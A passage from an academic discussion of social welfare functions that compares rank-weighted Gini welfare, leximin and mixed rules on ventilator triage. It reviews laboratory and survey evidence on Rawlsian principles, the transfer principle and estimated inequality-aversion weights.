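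Ordinary Gini weights produce the opposite switch. When ventilators are scarce, the few stronger patients who would get them occupy only the top ranks, where gains count for little, so the weights narrowly favor treating the weaker patients. With more ventilators, the additional stronger patients hold lower ranks, where gains count for more, and the weights favor treating the stronger patients instead. A planner who uses rank weights would therefore depart from the triage guidelines when ventilators are scarce, which is when the guidelines apply.

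However, an unchanged rule can explain some of the shift that doctors make. If the weaker patients outnumber the ventilators, some of them go untreated under any policy, so the minimum stays at 0.1. Any fixed mixture of the minimum and the mean that gives the mean some weight then favours the efficient policy. Leximin does not, because it also depends on how many people remain at the bottom.

The model rests on an axiom called increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome ranks above an equal one, it must still rank above it when everyone's utility shrinks in the same proportion. Echenique and colleagues argue that inequality is tolerable when survival requires it but not in times of abundance. Gini functions and power means satisfy both this axiom and its reverse, because scaling all utilities by the same factor never changes how they rank outcomes.

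The reverse axiom, decreasing inequality aversion, strengthens priority for the worst-off as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues illustrate this with incomes. One might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $25,000 and $95,000, because nobody should fall close to poverty. But if all the figures double, one might prefer $50,000 and $190,000 to two incomes of $100,000. They also cite Indonesia's response to the 1997 financial crisis, when the government directed scholarships to the poorest pupils.

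These cases don't show that people with lower utility should get more priority in bad times. A utilitarian would make both income choices if a dollar mattered much more below the poverty line than above it. Helping the worst-off means giving up a larger gain for someone else in the ventilator case, whereas the poorest pupils may also gain the most in the school case.

In the most extreme version of the reverse rule, the planner follows maximin until overall welfare passes a set level, and the utilitarian rule above it. With a level of 5, the outcome (5.01, 14.99) scores 10 and (5, 15) scores 5, so a loss of 0.01 to one person halves the score. This jump makes the rule hard to use with imprecise data, but the rule resembles the principle that most groups chose in the best-known experiments on Rawls.

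### Choosing a principle in the laboratory

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they drew from Rawls, that people who do not know their place in society would agree unanimously on a principle, and that this principle would be to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the full series of experiments, run at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

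Each group consisted of five students. They read about four principles: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, and maximising the average subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. They passed a test on these, made four practice choices for money and then discussed which principle should determine their final payments. The group could add other principles and had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. If it failed to agree, the experimenters picked an income distribution at random. Each student was then randomly assigned to an income class.

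One practice problem offered four distributions of household income, here in thousands of dollars. The last two rows are calculated assuming the five classes are equal in size.

| Income class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Mean | 21.6 | 20 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
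| Ordinary Gini welfare | 17.28 | 17.2 | 17.84 | 16.92 |

Maximising the average selects the first distribution and maximising the lowest income selects the fourth. A guaranteed minimum of $13,000 or $14,000 selects the third, which also has the highest ordinary Gini welfare.

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes instead of letting the discussion run. Among the 81 groups that chose a principle, including some that decided by majority, only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average, and about 78 per cent chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. The North American groups set that minimum at about $11,000 on average, slightly above the book's poverty level of $10,000. The Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000 on average.

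The discussions suggest that participants favoured a guaranteed minimum because they wanted nobody to starve, but worried that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work and take too much from those who earned more. These reasons concern need, desert and productivity, which a utility vector doesn't record. The popularity of a guaranteed minimum is therefore evidence against maximin as a description of what people would choose, but only weak evidence for any particular set of Gini weights, because nobody put such weights on the agenda.

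Frohlich and Oppenheimer make the stronger claim that a choice made without knowing one's own place has ethical standing if the participants are varied, their backgrounds do not explain the choice, and the group's decision reflects its members' preferences. The Polish and North American students differed in age, finances and attitudes to luck, yet under the standard conditions all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement chose a guaranteed minimum.

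The laboratory only partly reproduced Rawls's veil of ignorance, however, because participants still knew their talents and prospects. The stakes were also small. In the practice rounds, an income of $15,000 meant a payment of $1.50. To check whether this mattered, the experimenters ran versions with lower minimums and higher maximums, and others in which students started with $40 and chose how to distribute losses. Even so, a bad draw cost a few dollars, while Rawls's parties choose for their whole lives and cannot try again. Rawls could also say that his argument concerns what the parties have most reason to choose, and that students may reason badly. The experiments test his prediction that people would agree on the difference principle more directly than they test whether people ought to.

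### Whether people accept the transfer principle

All generalized Gini functions satisfy the transfer principle, but Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell found that many students rejected it in particular cases, in a questionnaire study published in 1992. Support was lowest for transfers that did not involve the people at the extremes of the distribution.

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) repeated the test with a representative sample of 1,028 French respondents, who compared the inequality of income distributions in imaginary societies. In their example, four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third gives 1 unit to the second. The transfer produces (1, 3, 4, 6) and raises ordinary Gini welfare from 2.375 to 2.5. But the poorest person is now further behind the second, and the richest has contributed nothing.

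Respondents agreed with the transfer principle in only 38 per cent of cases. Approval rose to 62 per cent for transfers in which everyone poorer than a recipient gains at least as much as the recipient, and everyone richer than a donor gives at least as much as the donor, as in the move from (1, 2, 5, 6) to (2, 3, 4, 5). Among respondents who answered four comprehension questions correctly, the figures were 52 and 67 per cent, so confusion explains only part of the opposition.

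Someone can consistently reject the first transfer and accept the second. With position weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst-off to best-off, the first transfer lowers the score from 3.3 to 3.1, while the second leaves it at 3.3. These weights rise between the second and third positions, so they fall outside the generalized Gini class. A defender of the transfer principle could reply that the respondents were judging incomes and inequality, not utilities and overall welfare.

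### Estimating the weights

Aymeric and Magdalou also fitted two formulas to each respondent's answers, one that averaged a power of each income and one that used the single-parameter Gini weights. The Gini formula fitted better for 70 per cent of respondents, and the median respondent's weights were very close to the ordinary Gini weights.

Other surveys give somewhat different answers. *Parameterizing standard measures of income and health inequality using choice experiments* surveyed a representative sample of the Swedish population and found that, when judging income inequality, the median respondent gave the poor more weight than the ordinary Gini does. Women and people in worse health gave the poor more weight than men and healthier people did.

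Robson and colleagues asked Dutch adults to choose between health programmes for two groups that expected 62 and 74 healthy years. Programme A always added 3 years for the worse-off group and 7 for the better-off. Programme B added 3 for the better-off, while its gain for the worse-off fell from 8 to 2 over seven questions. Someone who maximises total health switches to A when B's gain for the worse-off falls below 7, and someone who follows maximin switches when it falls below 3. Someone who still chooses B at 2 prefers a programme that is worse for both groups because it leaves a smaller gap.

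Of the 1,101 people who finished, 472 passed all the checks on answer quality and entered the main analysis. The paper reports that 89 per cent of participants would give up some total health for a more equal distribution. The median respondent gave up 2.5 of the 10 years that A offered, which corresponds to ε = 5.36. The second part of the study labelled the groups as the richest and poorest fifths of the population. Among respondents whose income weights could be estimated, about 52 per cent ignored the income labels, 31 per cent gave extra weight to the poor and 18 per cent gave extra weight to the rich.

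The median answer can also be read as a pair of rank weights. If a gain of 1.5 years for the worse-off group is worth a loss of 4 for the better-off, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, close to the ordinary Gini's 3/4 and 1/4. But all the questions started from the same two levels of health, so it is impossible to tell from the answers whether people care about rank or the size of the gap. An experiment would have to vary the gap to find out.

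Some patterns of choice do separate the rules. Schneider and Kim report that a mixture of the mean and the minimum explains a "social common ratio effect", which resembles a well-known pattern in choices between gambles. People who show the effect prefer a society in which everyone has 3,000 to one in which 80 per cent have 4,000 and the rest nothing, but they also prefer a society in which 20 per cent have 4,000 and the rest nothing to one in which 25 per cent have 3,000 and the rest nothing. The mixture can explain both choices because the minimum favours the equal society in the first pair but is zero for both societies in the second, where only the mean matters. The single-parameter Gini family cannot produce the reversal, because moving from the first pair to the second multiplies both scores by the same factor. For the ordinary Gini, the scores are 3,000 and 2,560 in the first pair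 and 187.5 and 160 in the second.

A 2025 study by Joan Costa-Font and Frank Cowell, cited by Echenique and colleagues, found that people with higher incomes are less averse to inequality. This could support decreasing inequality aversion, but it could also mean that people with more to lose from redistribution like it less.

Another problem with surveys is that several principles can each be popular even though no rule satisfies all of them. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* cites several experiments in support of balancing the interests of majorities and minorities, but the example of the 11 poor and 605 rich people shows that some plausible ways of protecting both lead to a contradiction. Counting supporters cannot show a planner which principle to give up, since the same people may support all of them.

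The median respondent may not represent the others. Aymeric and Magdalou found that the ordinary Gini weights matched the median respondent almost perfectly but described most individuals poorly. Only 10 to 36 per cent of respondents, depending on the estimation method, had weights consistent with the transfer principle. The match at the median is close because individual differences in opposite directions cancel out. A planner who adopts the median weights therefore needs a reason to side with the median, such as an argument for majority rule.
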